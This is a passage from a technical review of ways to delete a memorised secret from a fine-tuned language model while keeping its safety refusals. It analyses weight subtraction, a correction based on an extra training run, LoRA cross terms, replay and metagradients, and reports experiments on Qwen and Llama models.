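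The derivative does not predict this. A tiny starting difference would not have changed the sign of any gradient in these four steps, so DT is the identity matrix and r is zero. The whole error lies in ρ, because the memory is large enough to make one run finish early. In practice, AdamW's averages make such switches less abrupt. The example still suggests that plain subtraction should work better after a short safety run, which ends while the gradients are still large and consistent in both models, than after one that continues until the refusals are thoroughly learned.

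### Optimizer state from an earlier stage

In Sweeney's set-up, both of AdamW's averages start at zero when safety training begins, so the memory can influence the safety run only through the weights. If a company instead keeps the optimizer state from the memory stage, the memory can also influence the run through the two averages, which the saved update Δ_M does not include.

With β₁ = 0.9, the old average gradient keeps 90% of its size after one safety step, 81% after two, and so on. These remainders add up to nine times the original average, so if nothing else changed, the model would move about as far as in nine more memory steps at the safety stage's learning rate. This movement comes after the company has saved θ_AM, so subtracting Δ_M does not remove it. The average of squared gradients lasts much longer. With β₂ = 0.999, 37% of the old value remains after 1,000 steps, and it affects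 the size of every safety step until it fades.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured how much such differences matter. They took checkpoints of a 77-million-parameter language model, changed the weights or one of the optimizer's averages, m or v, by about one part in 100,000, and continued training the original and the altered copy on identical batches. After 200 steps, the distance between the two models' updates, relative to the size of an update, averaged 0.505 for changes to the weights, 0.507 for changes to m and 0.529 for changes to v. Changing only the optimizer's averages therefore separated the runs as much as changing the weights.

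The size of the effect depended on the checkpoint. When the weights were changed, the relative distance was 0.960 from step 2,000 and 0.039 from step 4,000. Much of this variation may come from the learning rate, which had a correlation of 0.984 with the final distance across ten checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo, a pre-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, the altered copies' most likely next token differed from the original's only 2.3% of the time after 200 steps, but about a third of their longer generated texts still differed. Fine-tuning usually starts from a pre-trained model and uses a low learning rate, so the OLMo result is probably the better guide. However, the disturbances were random, unlike the state left by a memory stage.

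Optimizer state also matters if the company deletes the memory and then resumes training. *Form and Function* (Stewart, 2026) studied this for online L-BFGS, an optimizer that stores recent pairs of weight changes and gradient changes and uses them to estimate curvature. The test problems were synthetic and convex, with 25 weights by default. Stewart deleted five examples from the training history, applied different corrections, and compared the subsequent training with that of an optimizer that had never processed those examples.

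When the deleted examples were recent, correcting only the weights reduced the immediate error from 331 to 123. But the cumulative error over the following steps fell by less than 2%, because the stored pairs still reflected the deleted data and kept influencing each update. Replaying the recent history without those examples rebuilt both the weights and the stored pairs, which brought the error to zero.

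Across all experiments, Stewart reports a cumulative error of 5.62 × 10⁷ after correcting only the weights, compared with 1.69 × 10⁷ after no correction. A few very bad runs may account for this threefold gap, since in the breakdowns by type of loss and type of deletion, the error after correcting only the weights was within 7% of the error after no correction. Clearing all the stored pairs helped in the aggregate but did not restore the missing trajectory, because the deleted data had already influenced the weights. These figures do not carry over to the company's model, because AdamW stores different information and neural networks are not convex.

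Some methods that rescale weight updates also edit the optimizer's state. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), a method for continual training, interpolates AdamW's two averages and step count along with the weights, which can make the step count a fraction. Plain subtraction changes only the weights. This is enough if the edited model goes straight into use, because a model doesn't need its optimizer to answer questions.

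### LoRA factors and their product

A LoRA adapter acts through the product BA of its two thin matrices, so "the memory update" can mean either of two things. The company can subtract the changes in B and A separately, or it can subtract the change in their product. The results differ even when each matrix is a single number. Let the adapter (B, A) pass through these states:

(1, 1) → (2, 1.5) → (2.5, 2)

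The memory stage adds 1 to factor B and 0.5 to factor A, which raises their product from 1 to 3. Safety training then raises the product to 5, with B at 2.5 and A at 2. Subtracting the memory stage's changes from these final factors leaves 1.5 for each, so the product is 2.25. Subtracting the memory stage's change to the product instead gives 5 − 2 = 3.

The gap of 0.75 consists of cross terms. With Δ for the memory stage's changes and S for the safety stage's changes, subtracting the product change leaves

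S_B ΔA + ΔB S_A = 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.75

more than subtracting the factor changes. Each term multiplies what one stage did to one factor by what the other stage did to the other factor. Neither stage produced these terms alone.

Which method is right depends on what safety training would have done without the memory. If it would have changed the factors by the same amounts, the never-taught product is 2.25. If it would have changed the product by the same amount, the never-taught product is 3. In general neither assumption holds, because the gradient for each factor contains the other factor. If G is the gradient with respect to the product, the gradients with respect to the factors are

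GAᵀ for B, and BᵀG for A

A memory that changes A therefore changes how fast safety training moves B, even if the safety loss has no curvature in the product. If G = −1 everywhere, one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the never-taught adapter from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), with product 1.21. The same step moves the adapter with the memory from (2, 1.5) to (2.15, 1.7), with product 3.655. Subtracting the memory's original change to the factors gives a product of 1.38, and subtracting its original change to the product gives 1.655, so neither recovers 1.21. Subtraction fails here because the low-rank form alone creates curvature, which makes the memory update in the factors grow and change direction, from (1, 0.5) to (1.05, 0.6).

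Research on merging adapters gives some idea of how much cross terms affect behaviour. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merging the factors of different adapters separately, rather than merging their products, typically lowered performance by more than 10% on average. *CFLoRA* (2026) describes the same mismatch in federated training, where a server averages adapters that several participants trained on their own data, and notes that the error compounds from round to round.

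Part of such a loss can come from scale. If a merge averages N adapters factor by factor, each adapter's own product receives a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N, so with two adapters each keeps a quarter of its effect instead of half. *Mostly Reading* (2026) separated the effect of scale from that of cross terms. With the weights matched, cross terms still lowered scores by about ten points on eight vision tasks. But for adapters that stored the contents of documents, merges with cross terms scored about as well as merges without them, and sometimes slightly better. The harm from cross terms can thus depend on what the adapters hold. These experiments added independently trained adapters, whereas the company wants to subtract one stage of a single adapter's training history.

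Comparing adapters with the never-taught model raises the same ambiguity, because the distance between factors can be large even when the models' behaviour is identical. For example, the factors (2, 1.5) and (1, 3) both have the product 3, so they produce the same model.

Sweeney's LoRA experiments treat the adapter's numbers as the weights, so plain subtraction there means subtracting the changes in the factors. This keeps the edited adapter at rank 8. Subtracting the change in their product instead combines the products of three rank-8 adapters, so the result can have a rank of up to 24. The company would then need a larger adapter or have to add the result to the frozen matrix.

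## Correcting the subtraction, and the cost of retraining instead

Plain subtraction fails because safety training changes the memory update before the company subtracts it. If the company could estimate the carried direction p, it could subtract that instead. Sweeney estimates p with one extra training run and calls the correction a process sidecar.

### Estimating the carried direction

The extra run repeats the safety training from θ_A − Δ_M, the point the memory stage would have reached if it had moved every weight the same distance the other way. The data, their order, the random seed and the optimizer settings stay the same. With u for the memory update Δ_M, half the difference between the two endpoints estimates p:

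p̂ = ½[T(θ_A + u) − T(θ_A − u)]

The first endpoint is the current model, θ_AMS, so only the second requires a new run. Subtracting u from p̂ gives r̂, an estimate of the carried difference. The edited model is

θ̂(λ, γ) = θ_AMS − λu − γr̂

In the two-weight example, with gradient descent and a safety target of x + y = 2, the extra run starts at (−1, 0). Its first step adds 0.75 to each weight and its second adds 0.375, so it ends at (0.125, 1.125). The original run ended at (1.375, 0.375). Subtracting the extra run's endpoint from the original's and halving the result gives (0.625, −0.375), which equals p, and r̂ is (−0.375, −0.375). With λ = γ = 1, the edit recovers the never-taught model, (0.75, 0.75). The estimate is exact because the training map is linear in this example.

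When both coefficients are 1, u drops out of the formula and the edited model is the average of the two endpoints:

θ_AMS − p̂ = ½[T(θ_A + u) + T(θ_A − u)]

The correction therefore approximates the never-taught model by averaging two models that started at equal distances on either side of θ_A.

### The error of a full-size step

Subtracting the exact p would leave the remainder ρ, whose length is at most (L₂/2)‖u‖². Estimating p from two endpoints adds an error of at most (L₃/6)‖u‖³, where L₃ bounds the third derivative of T. Halving the length of the memory update u would cut this second bound to an eighth. Sweeney cautiously adds the two bounds. The third-order terms cancel in the average of the endpoints, so the leading error is second-order and the next is fourth-order.

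*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) traces this kind of error to individual steps. It compares two AdamW runs that differ in one gradient and share all later batches. At each later step, the true difference between the runs departs slightly from the linear prediction, and the remaining steps carry that departure forward. Some of the departure comes from units that are active in one run and inactive in the other. The same reasoning applies to a difference in starting weights, so ρ is the sum of the departures during safety training, each magnified or shrunk by the steps that followed.

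The estimate p̂ is not a derivative, which describes the effect of an infinitely small change. The company could approximate the derivative by starting two runs at θ_A + εu and θ_A − εu, for a small ε, and dividing the difference between their endpoints by 2ε. Sweeney sets ε to 1, which saves a run because the endpoint for +u already exists.

A smaller ε would not necessarily give a better edit. In the earlier example with steps of fixed size, the derivative is the identity matrix, so subtracting the exact p is the same as plain subtraction and gives a model 0.707 away from the never-taught one. The run from (−1, 0) ends at (0, 1) after four steps. Averaging that endpoint with θ_AMS, which is (1.5, 0.5), gives (0.75, 0.75), which is 0.354 away from the never-taught (1, 1). The full-size step captures part of the effect of the memory run finishing early, which a tiny step would miss.

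Large networks can also stop responding linearly after very small weight changes. When Liu and colleagues raised their weight perturbations from one part in a million to one part in ten thousand, the distance between the models after 200 steps changed little, although a proportional response would have grown a hundredfold. For this reason, they ran pairs of models instead of extrapolating from the derivative. These were pre-training runs, however, and fine-tuning is probably less sensitive to small changes.

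### Choosing the two coefficients

Setting γ = 0 gives plain subtraction. Setting γ = λ subtracts a multiple of p̂, as the first-order theory recommends. Sweeney's argument for other values concerns the second-order part of ρ, written q here. With the exact r, the distance from the never-taught model is approximately

θ̂(λ, γ) − θ_AS ≈ q + (1 − λ)p + (λ − γ)r

When γ = λ, the last term is zero, so the edit can offset q only along p. If γ is chosen separately, the edit can also offset q along r. In the fixed-step example, λ = 1 and γ = 2 recover (1, 1) exactly.

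Sweeney proves that, close to the never-taught model, the best edit with two free coefficients scores at least as well on validation data as the best edit with γ = λ. The proof requires the validation objective to curve upwards in every direction the two coefficients can reach. This condition held in three of the eight trials checked with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the case for the second coefficient rests mainly on experiments.

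Those experiments tried four values of λ from 0.75 to 1.5 and six values of γ from −0.5 to 2. Of the 24 combinations, four are plain subtraction and two have γ = λ. Trying them all requires testing but no further training. An edit qualifies if it meets three conditions on validation data:

- The secret AUC is at most 0.60.
- Skill retention is at least 0.90. This score is 1 while the loss on ordinary tasks stays within a tolerance of the current model's, and falls linearly beyond that.
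- The refusal preference rate, the share of refusal prompts on which the model favours refusing, is at least 0.99.

Sweeney chooses the qualifying edit with the largest refusal margin and breaks ties by choosing the one that changes the weights least. Sweeney never uses θ_AS or the test data to make this choice.

As stated, the first condition limits the AUC, not the calibrated score, so an edit with an AUC of 0.1 would qualify even though its calibrated score is 0.9. This doesn't seem to have happened often, since the chosen edits had an average calibrated score of about 0.54.

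A more basic problem is that the edit with the largest refusal margin may not be the one closest to the never-taught model. In the gradient-descent example, if all 24 edits qualify and we use the lowest safety loss as a proxy for the largest margin, we would select λ = 1.25 and γ = 2, which has a safety loss of zero. That edit is 0.395 from the never-taught model, even though the candidates included the exact answer, λ = γ = 1.

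The coefficients chosen in practice fit this concern. In 20 trials with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rule selected γ = 2 fourteen times and γ = −0.5 six times. In 20 new trials, it selected γ = 2 seven times and γ = −0.5 thirteen times. These values are the two ends of the range, and a negative γ adds part of r̂, which should be subtracted according to the theory. The edits preserved refusals better than plain subtraction did, but the second coefficient may have worked more as a control for refusal strength than as a correction towards θ_AS.

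### Retraining for the same price

The extra run uses the same data and number of steps as safety training from θ_A, so the two take about the same amount of compute. But safety training from θ_A produces the exact never-taught model, with no coefficients to choose. The company must have θ_A, or be able to compute it, for the extra run too, because that run starts from θ_A − Δ_M. In these experiments, a whole trial took about ten minutes for the smallest model and 30 to 60 minutes for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

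Sweeney replies that editing preserves the shipped model's "trajectory-specific characteristics", which a retrained model would not share. Sweeney's examples are the order of the data, the evolution of the optimizer state and integration with downstream systems. Data order is not a difference here, because θ_AS has the same order. The optimizer state matters little, since the edit changes only the weights and does not produce a matching state.

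The third applies when the model has gone through later training stages that the company cannot repeat. For example, the company may no longer have the user feedback it trained the model on, or a customer may have fine-tuned the model on private data. Replacing that model with θ_AS would discard everything it learned in those stages.

Even then, the run from θ_A is more useful than the run from θ_A − Δ_M. It produces θ_AS, so the company can subtract θ_AMS − θ_AS from the latest weights. This difference contains everything the memory had changed by the end of safety training, including ρ, whereas p̂ only approximates it. Both edits ignore how the later stages changed the difference, so the original problem recurs one stage later. If the company cannot repeat the safety training either, it can make neither edit. Sweeney's reply therefore supports editing a model in place, but not starting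 the extra run at θ_A − Δ_M.

A linear approximation could save work if the company held many separate memories and had to delete any combination of them at short notice. Twenty memories have more than a million combinations. If the memories' effects added up, the company could precompute one direction per memory and use those to handle every combination. The effects do add up to first order, but Sweeney leaves the removal of several memories as an open problem.

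### Replaying training from a log

To retrain from θ_A with the same randomness, the company must be able to reproduce its safety run. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that records what this requires. For each microbatch, a small group of examples that the model processes together, the system writes a 32-byte record that includes the random seed, learning rate and step number. It stores the examples' identifiers, in order, in a separate list. To delete examples, the system loads a checkpoint from before their first use and repeats the training from there, replacing each deleted example with a blank sequence that has zero weight. It skips any step in which every example was deleted.

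If the company's memory stage contained only the codes, replay would skip that stage and continue with safety training from θ_A, producing θ_AS. This is the same remedy as retraining, with records that make it exactly reproducible. Abdullah X tested replay on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, by deleting a random 5% of the training records. The result matched a separate run without those records in every weight and in the optimizer state.

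The records and identifiers for that run took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The operator must also keep the remaining training data and use the same software and type of hardware. The system cannot reconstruct an unlogged run, and the tests covered only single-GPU training.

Replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183, because the deleted records were scattered and the first came near the start. Even with a checkpoint before every step, deleting one randomly placed record would mean repeating half the run on average, and deleting 20 would mean repeating 95% of it. A memory taught in a single late stage takes much less time to remove this way, because only the stages after it need repeating.

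Abdullah X also found that "the model without the data" can mean several things, because different methods of training on the same remaining data produce different weights. On a 160-million-parameter model, dropping the deleted examples from their batches, or packing the remaining examples into new batches, gave weights at a distance of between 0.33 and 3.24 from those that replay produced. The company avoids this ambiguity if it taught the codes in a separate training stage.

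### Differentiating through training

The company could also compute p as an exact derivative, using Sweeney's AdamW recursion. This requires three extra numbers per trainable weight and one product with the curvature matrix at each step. However, the recursion follows the training run that starts from θ_A, so the company would train the never-taught model in the process.

The company could instead carry u along the original safety run, which starts from θ_AM, before anyone asks for a deletion. By a Taylor expansion around θ_AM, subtracting the result from θ_AMS also leaves only a second-order error. The deletion would then need no training, but the company would pay for the extra computation even if no request ever came.

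Most recent work runs the calculation backwards. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, compute metagradients, the derivatives of one output of the trained model with respect to choices made before training. This requires the training run's states in reverse order, and saving all of them takes too much space. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few and recreates the others by repeating parts of the run. For T steps, it stores roughly k log_k(T) states and does the equivalent of 1 + log_k(T) training runs, where the user chooses k. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, it stores about 30 states and does the equivalent of four runs.

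*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses this algorithm to predict how a model's loss on a test example would change if some training examples were missing. Each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for many test examples by differentiating combinations of outputs, and pairs each backward pass with a forward one.

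One backward pass could estimate how much the memory changed the refusal margin, because the margin is a single number. Computing all of p this way would take one backward pass per trainable weight, but a single forward pass is enough.

| Method | What the company must keep | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | Δ_M | Almost none | Weights that still contain r and ρ |
| Process sidecar | θ_A, Δ_M, safety data, order and seed | One safety run, plus tests of the edits | Approximation to θ_AS |
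| Safety training from θ_A | θ_A, safety data, order and seed | One safety run | θ_AS |
| Replay from a log | Checkpoint, log, remaining data, matching software and hardware | All retained training after the checkpoint | Exact weights and optimizer state |
| Forward derivative along the original run | The carried direction | Extra work during safety training, almost none at deletion | Approximation to θ_AS |
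| Metagradient | Training data and settings, plus about k log_k(T) states during the calculation | Three to five times the cost of training, per output | Predicted change in one output |

Derivatives predict the results of retraining well in some settings. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data from a LoRA fine-tuning run on the language model Gemma-2B, their predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, and deleting an entire memory stage removes a lot. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give infinite or unhelpful metagradients unless the trainer first modifies the routines to respond more smoothly.

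Long runs are harder still. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter model trained from scratch for 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, it fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, although that test also used smaller batches. A company with a long safety run would therefore have to check the derivative against a run from θ_A, which would itself produce the never-taught model.

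## Experiments that subtract a memory after safety training

A company that wants to avoid retraining doesn't have the never-taught model, but an experimenter can train one and compare each edit with it, as Sweeney did in June 2026. Plain subtraction appeared to remove the codes, lowering the calibrated secret AUC to about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. But the edited model preferred refusing by a smaller margin than the never-taught model did, and the two-coefficient edit closed more of that gap in every trial. The experiments therefore show that plain subtraction failed to preserve refusals, but they don't show that the memory survived.

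A score of 0.54 is close to chance, because a model that knows nothing about the codes would score about 0.53. For such a model, each true code lands at a random rank among its 31 decoys, and the ordinary AUC, averaged over 64 codes, typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. The calibrated score counts a difference in either direction as leakage, so it comes out above 0.5. The selection rule's limit on the secret AUC also helps to keep the score low.

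### What happened in each trial

Each trial followed the company's order of teaching ordinary skills, then codes, then refusals, with a separate run for the never-taught model. The refusal data included prompts about the same projects as well as decoys. All of this training changed only rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices.

The three main models were small by the standards of 2026. They were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Sweeney ran 20 trials on each model, in five groups of four. Each group used its own subset of codes and its own validation prompts.

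Sweeney applied the same selection rule separately to each kind of edit, choosing from four values of λ for plain subtraction and from all 24 combinations of λ and γ for the two-coefficient edit. Plain subtraction also had to meet the 99% condition on refusal preference, so a model that passed still refused, but with less confidence than the never-taught model.

Less confidence could still matter, for example if an attacker pushes the model towards an answer. But refusal closure alone does not show how much confidence the model lost, because it is measured relative to the gap between the unedited model and the never-taught one. A closure gain of 0.347 multiplies the odds of a refusal over a compliant answer by about 8 if that gap is 6 in log-probability, but by only about 1.19 if the gap is 0.5.

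### Gains over plain subtraction

The two-coefficient edit beat plain subtraction in all 60 of the original trials. Sweeney then fixed the procedure and repeated the comparison with new data seeds, adding Qwen3-8B, a larger model. The edit also beat plain subtraction in all 70 of these trials.

| Model | Mean gain in refusal closure, original trials | Mean gain, new trials | 95% interval, new trials |
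|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | +0.438 | +0.402 | 0.351 to 0.452 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | +0.347 | +0.323 | 0.273 to 0.373 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.334 | +0.235 | 0.202 to 0.270 |
| Qwen3 8B | none run | +0.354 | 0.297 to 0.413 |

The gains barely changed on the Qwen-2.5 models. On Llama, the gain shrank by about 30% and fell below the original 95% interval's lower bound of 0.288. The effect is repeatable on Llama, but the first estimate of its size was probably too high. The 8B model had 10 trials and the others had 20 each. Sweeney increased some of these sample sizes during the experiment and documented each change before running the extra trials.

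Sweeney also ran 11 trials on Qwen3.5-9B. That model mixes ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, so its results could reflect either its size or its architecture. Sweeney added the 8B model, a standard transformer, to separate the two. The gain was about as large on the 8B model as on the 1.5B, so the problem shows no sign of disappearing as models grow within this range.

Sweeney treats the unbroken run of wins as the main statistical evidence. If both edits were equally likely to win each trial, the probability of 20 wins out of 20 on one model would be about one in a million. Trials within a group may not be independent, so Sweeney also averages the results within each group. All 15 group averages from the original trials favour the two-coefficient edit. Under equal odds, the probability of that result would be 1 in 32,768.

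The two methods never had equal odds of winning, however, because the 24 candidates for the two-coefficient edit include all four candidates for plain subtraction, and the same rule chooses from both lists. On the validation data, the best candidate from the longer list can never score lower than the best from the shorter one. The two-coefficient edit will then also win on the test data as long as refusal margins on one set of prompts predict those on the other. The run of wins shows that they do, but it would look much the same if the second coefficient only gave the company a way to strengthen refusals, so the size of the gain is more informative than the number of wins.

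The search for plain subtraction was also narrow, with no λ below 0.75, although 0.625 best matched the never-taught weights in the two-weight example. If safety training had shrunk the memory update, a smaller λ might have removed the codes while weakening refusals less, or it might have left too much of the codes in the model to qualify. Testing a few smaller values would have settled this without further training.

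### Comparison with other removal methods

Sweeney compared these edits with three methods that remove a memory by training the model further. The simplest is gradient ascent on the codes, which Sweeney combined with terms that kept the loss low on ordinary skills and general safety prompts:

L = −α_forget L_forget + α_skill L_skill + α_safety L_safety

The minus sign makes the optimizer increase the loss on the codes, and the three weights set how much each goal counts. Gradient ascent made the codes harder to extract, but it eliminated the model's refusals.

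| Method | Model | Runs | Refusal closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 6 settings | −15 to −33 |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 6 settings | −33 to −55 |
| Gradient ascent, default setting | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 5 trials | −43.4 (mean) |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen3.5 9B | 1 trial | −38.7 |
| Gradient ascent, structured secrets | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 5 trials | −146.8 (mean) |
| NPO | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 5 trials | −1.33 (mean) |
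| RMU | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 5 trials | about 0 |

A closure of −43.4 means that the refusal margin fell by 43.4 times the gap between the unedited and never-taught models. If that gap were 0.5, the margin would fall by 21.7 in log-probability, enough to reverse almost any preference for refusing. The damage persisted when Sweeney changed how much weight forgetting and general safety received. One of the six settings gave general safety twice the weight of forgetting. On the 1.5B model, even the best setting had a closure of about −33.

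Sweeney explains the direction of this damage with a Taylor series. If g and H are the gradient and curvature of the safety loss, a step of size α in direction d changes that loss by approximately

α g·d + ½α² dᵀHd

Safety training leaves g small, so the second term can dominate. That term is positive when d has positive curvature, and then a step that helps the model forget also weakens its refusals. This argument applies to small steps and, as Sweeney acknowledges, cannot predict closures as low as −43.

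A general breakdown of the model is a likely cause of such extreme values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced this kind of collapse to gradient ascent, which keeps making full-strength updates on examples the model has already forgotten. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with gradient ascent on data about invented authors ended up repeating single words such as "always". A model in that state can give extremely low probabilities to any sensible sentence, so its refusal margin is a poor guide to whether it would agree to a request.

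Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the remedy that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed. It also lowers the probability of the unwanted text, but it pushes less as that probability falls. If x is the current probability of a code divided by its probability before removal, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

2x^β / (1 + x^β)

This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, the value Sweeney used, it is still 0.40 after the probability has fallen a millionfold. There are about 3 × 10¹⁶ possible codes of the form AAA-1234-AAA-1234, so if the model goes from producing a code with certainty to producing it only at chance, the factor falls to about 0.04. The smaller gradient may explain why NPO did far less damage than gradient ascent, though NPO still left refusals weaker than in the unedited model.

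The third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activations on the unwanted material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as acting on a small window of feed-forward layers. RMU changed little in Sweeney's trials, and the secret AUC stayed high. However, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower a model's scores on hazardous biology questions without greatly reducing its general knowledge.

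One possible reason for the difference is that Sweeney's RMU run changed weights in layers 3 to 5 of the base model, while the codes were in adapters throughout the network. A correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar mismatch. Its authors trained facts into some layers and ran gradient ascent on others, and they could still recover the facts afterwards.

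Sweeney tried only one configuration each of RMU and NPO, which is too few to rank the methods, and lists broader tuning of RMU as future work. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine removal methods on models that take both images and text. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU clearly beat KL Min, which appeared to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min won by a wide margin.

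The training baselines were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on general safety prompts, whereas the safety run that the two-coefficient edit requires included the refusals about the projects. A closer baseline, which Sweeney did not include, would subtract the memory update and then repeat the refusal training on the edited model, using the same data and the same amount of training. This would not in general reproduce the weights of a model that was never taught the memory, but it might restore the refusal margin, which is what these trials measured.

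### Sparse versions of the memory update

Two other baselines changed the memory update before subtracting it. Both come from model merging, which combines the weight changes of several fine-tuned models into one. *TIES-Merging* (2023) discards the smallest changes and then resolves disagreements in sign between models. Sweeney had only one update to subtract and used only the trimming. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. For instance, if DARE keeps each change with probability 0.2, it multiplies the changes it keeps by five, so the update stays the same on average.

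Sweeney tried each method with 12 combinations of λ and the share of changes kept, in five trials on the 1.5B model. DARE did no better than plain subtraction, with a mean closure 0.005 lower. This would be expected if a thinned update acts much like the original, as it seemed to in tests by Yu, Yu and colleagues, where fine-tuned models kept almost all their abilities when DARE removed 90% of the changes. DARE also had three times as many candidates to choose from as plain subtraction, so the result suggests that more candidates alone do not raise refusal closure.

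Trimming the smallest changes helped in all five trials, by 0.110 on average, but the two-coefficient edit still beat the trimmed version by 0.354. Sweeney takes this as support for the theory, arguing that no trimmed copy of the original update can contain what safety training added to it. But the lower bound on plain subtraction covers only multiples of u, and a trimmed copy points in a somewhat different direction, so trimming could remove part of the error. It seems to have recovered about a quarter of the two-coefficient edit's gain in those trials.

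### How much of the gain comes from the carried direction

If the first-order theory explains the gain, subtracting only a multiple of the carried direction p (γ = λ) should produce most of it. Sweeney tested this one-coefficient correction on the original grid. The grid contained only two such points, at 1 and 1.5, so Sweeney also tried 24 evenly spaced values between 0.75 and 1.5. The two-coefficient edit beat both versions in every trial.

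Sweeney reports how far the two-coefficient edit outperformed each alternative. All the comparisons use the same 20 trials per model, so subtracting one mean from another gives the lead of the one-coefficient correction over plain subtraction. The last two columns below are calculated this way and are not Sweeney's own figures.

| Model | Two-coefficient edit over plain subtraction | Over 2-point correction | Over 24-point correction | 2-point correction over plain (derived) | 24-point correction over plain (derived) |
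|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | +0.438 | +0.202 | +0.202 | +0.236 | +0.236 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | +0.347 | +0.364 | +0.305 | −0.017 | +0.042 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.334 | +0.381 | +0.243 | −0.047 | +0.091 |

With two points, the theory-based correction beat plain subtraction only on the smallest model. With 24 points, it beat plain subtraction on all three models, but it had six times as many candidates. Its lead was 54% of the full gain on the 0.5B model, 12% on the 1.5B model and 27% on Llama. On the 1.5B model, trimming the smallest changes gained more (0.110) than subtracting the carried direction (0.042), even though trimming uses no information about the safety run. The trimming figure comes from only five trials, in which the two-coefficient edit also did better than usual.

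The two versions of the correction give the same result on the 0.5B model, to three decimal places. The only setting they share is λ = γ = 1.5, so the rule may have chosen it nearly every time. That would mean subtracting 1.5 times the estimated carried direction, more than the amount derived from the theory. When Sweeney extended the range of γ to 5 on this model, the rule chose γ = 2.5, well inside the new range, and λ = 1.5, still at its upper limit.

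Most of the gain on the other two models therefore came from choosing γ separately from λ. The values chosen are hard to reconcile with an approach to the never-taught weights. To first order, the two-coefficient edit misses those weights by

(1 − λ)u + (1 − γ)r

The part of this error perpendicular to u is (1 − γ)r⊥, whatever the value of λ. Plain subtraction (γ = 0) leaves r⊥, and γ = 1 removes it. With γ = 2, the edit overshoots and leaves an error of the same length in the opposite direction. With γ = −0.5, the error is 1.5 times as long as r⊥.

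In the 10 trials on the 8B model, the rule chose −0.5 seven times and 2 three times. It had also chosen only these two values in the 40 trials on the 1.5B model. So the first-order theory did not predict in any of these 50 trials that the chosen edit would have a smaller perpendicular error than plain subtraction.

Setting γ = 2 could be justified because the estimate of r can be too small, as in the example with fixed-size steps, where γ = 2 gave the exact answer. Second-order effects could also make it better to overshoot.

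The same defence does not work for γ = −0.5. That value could reduce the perpendicular error only if the neglected remainder were at least 1.25 times as long as r⊥ and pointed largely against it. The first-order approximation would then be too poor to justify the correction.

The choices fit the simpler explanation that the second coefficient mainly controls refusal strength. The local slope of the safety loss determines which direction along r̂ strengthens refusals, and the rule selects the furthest value in that direction on the grid. Sweeney explains the sign similarly and emphasizes that the meaningful quantity is λ − γ, not γ alone. The sign of λ − γ was also inconsistent, with a 6 to 5 split on the 9B model.

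Under this explanation, the company can still use the carried difference as a direction for strengthening refusals without bringing back the codes. Whether it works better than other directions is unknown. Sweeney notes that the 24-point comparison controls for the number of candidates but not for the choice of a different second direction. One alternative is the original safety update, θ_AMS − θ_AM, which the company can compute from two saved models without an extra training run. If adding a little more of that update gave the same gain in refusal closure, the extra run would be unnecessary.

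Sweeney also does not report the angle between u and p. This angle would show how far safety training had turned the memory update, and therefore how much error plain subtraction must leave. Refusal closure cannot substitute for this angle, because a model can behave more like a retrained model while its internal activations become less like that model's. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared models after removal with a reference trained only on the retained data. Of the models classed as healthy, 78% had moved closer to the reference in their scores, but 94% had moved farther from it in internal activations.

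### Random codes, attacks and replication

Random codes may be unusually easy to remove. Chew and colleagues applied NPO to real faces and landmarks that their models had learned in pre-training, and to invented ones learned in fine-tuning. With identical settings, performance on the invented ones dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. They argue that fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, whereas older knowledge is entangled with much else that the model relies on.

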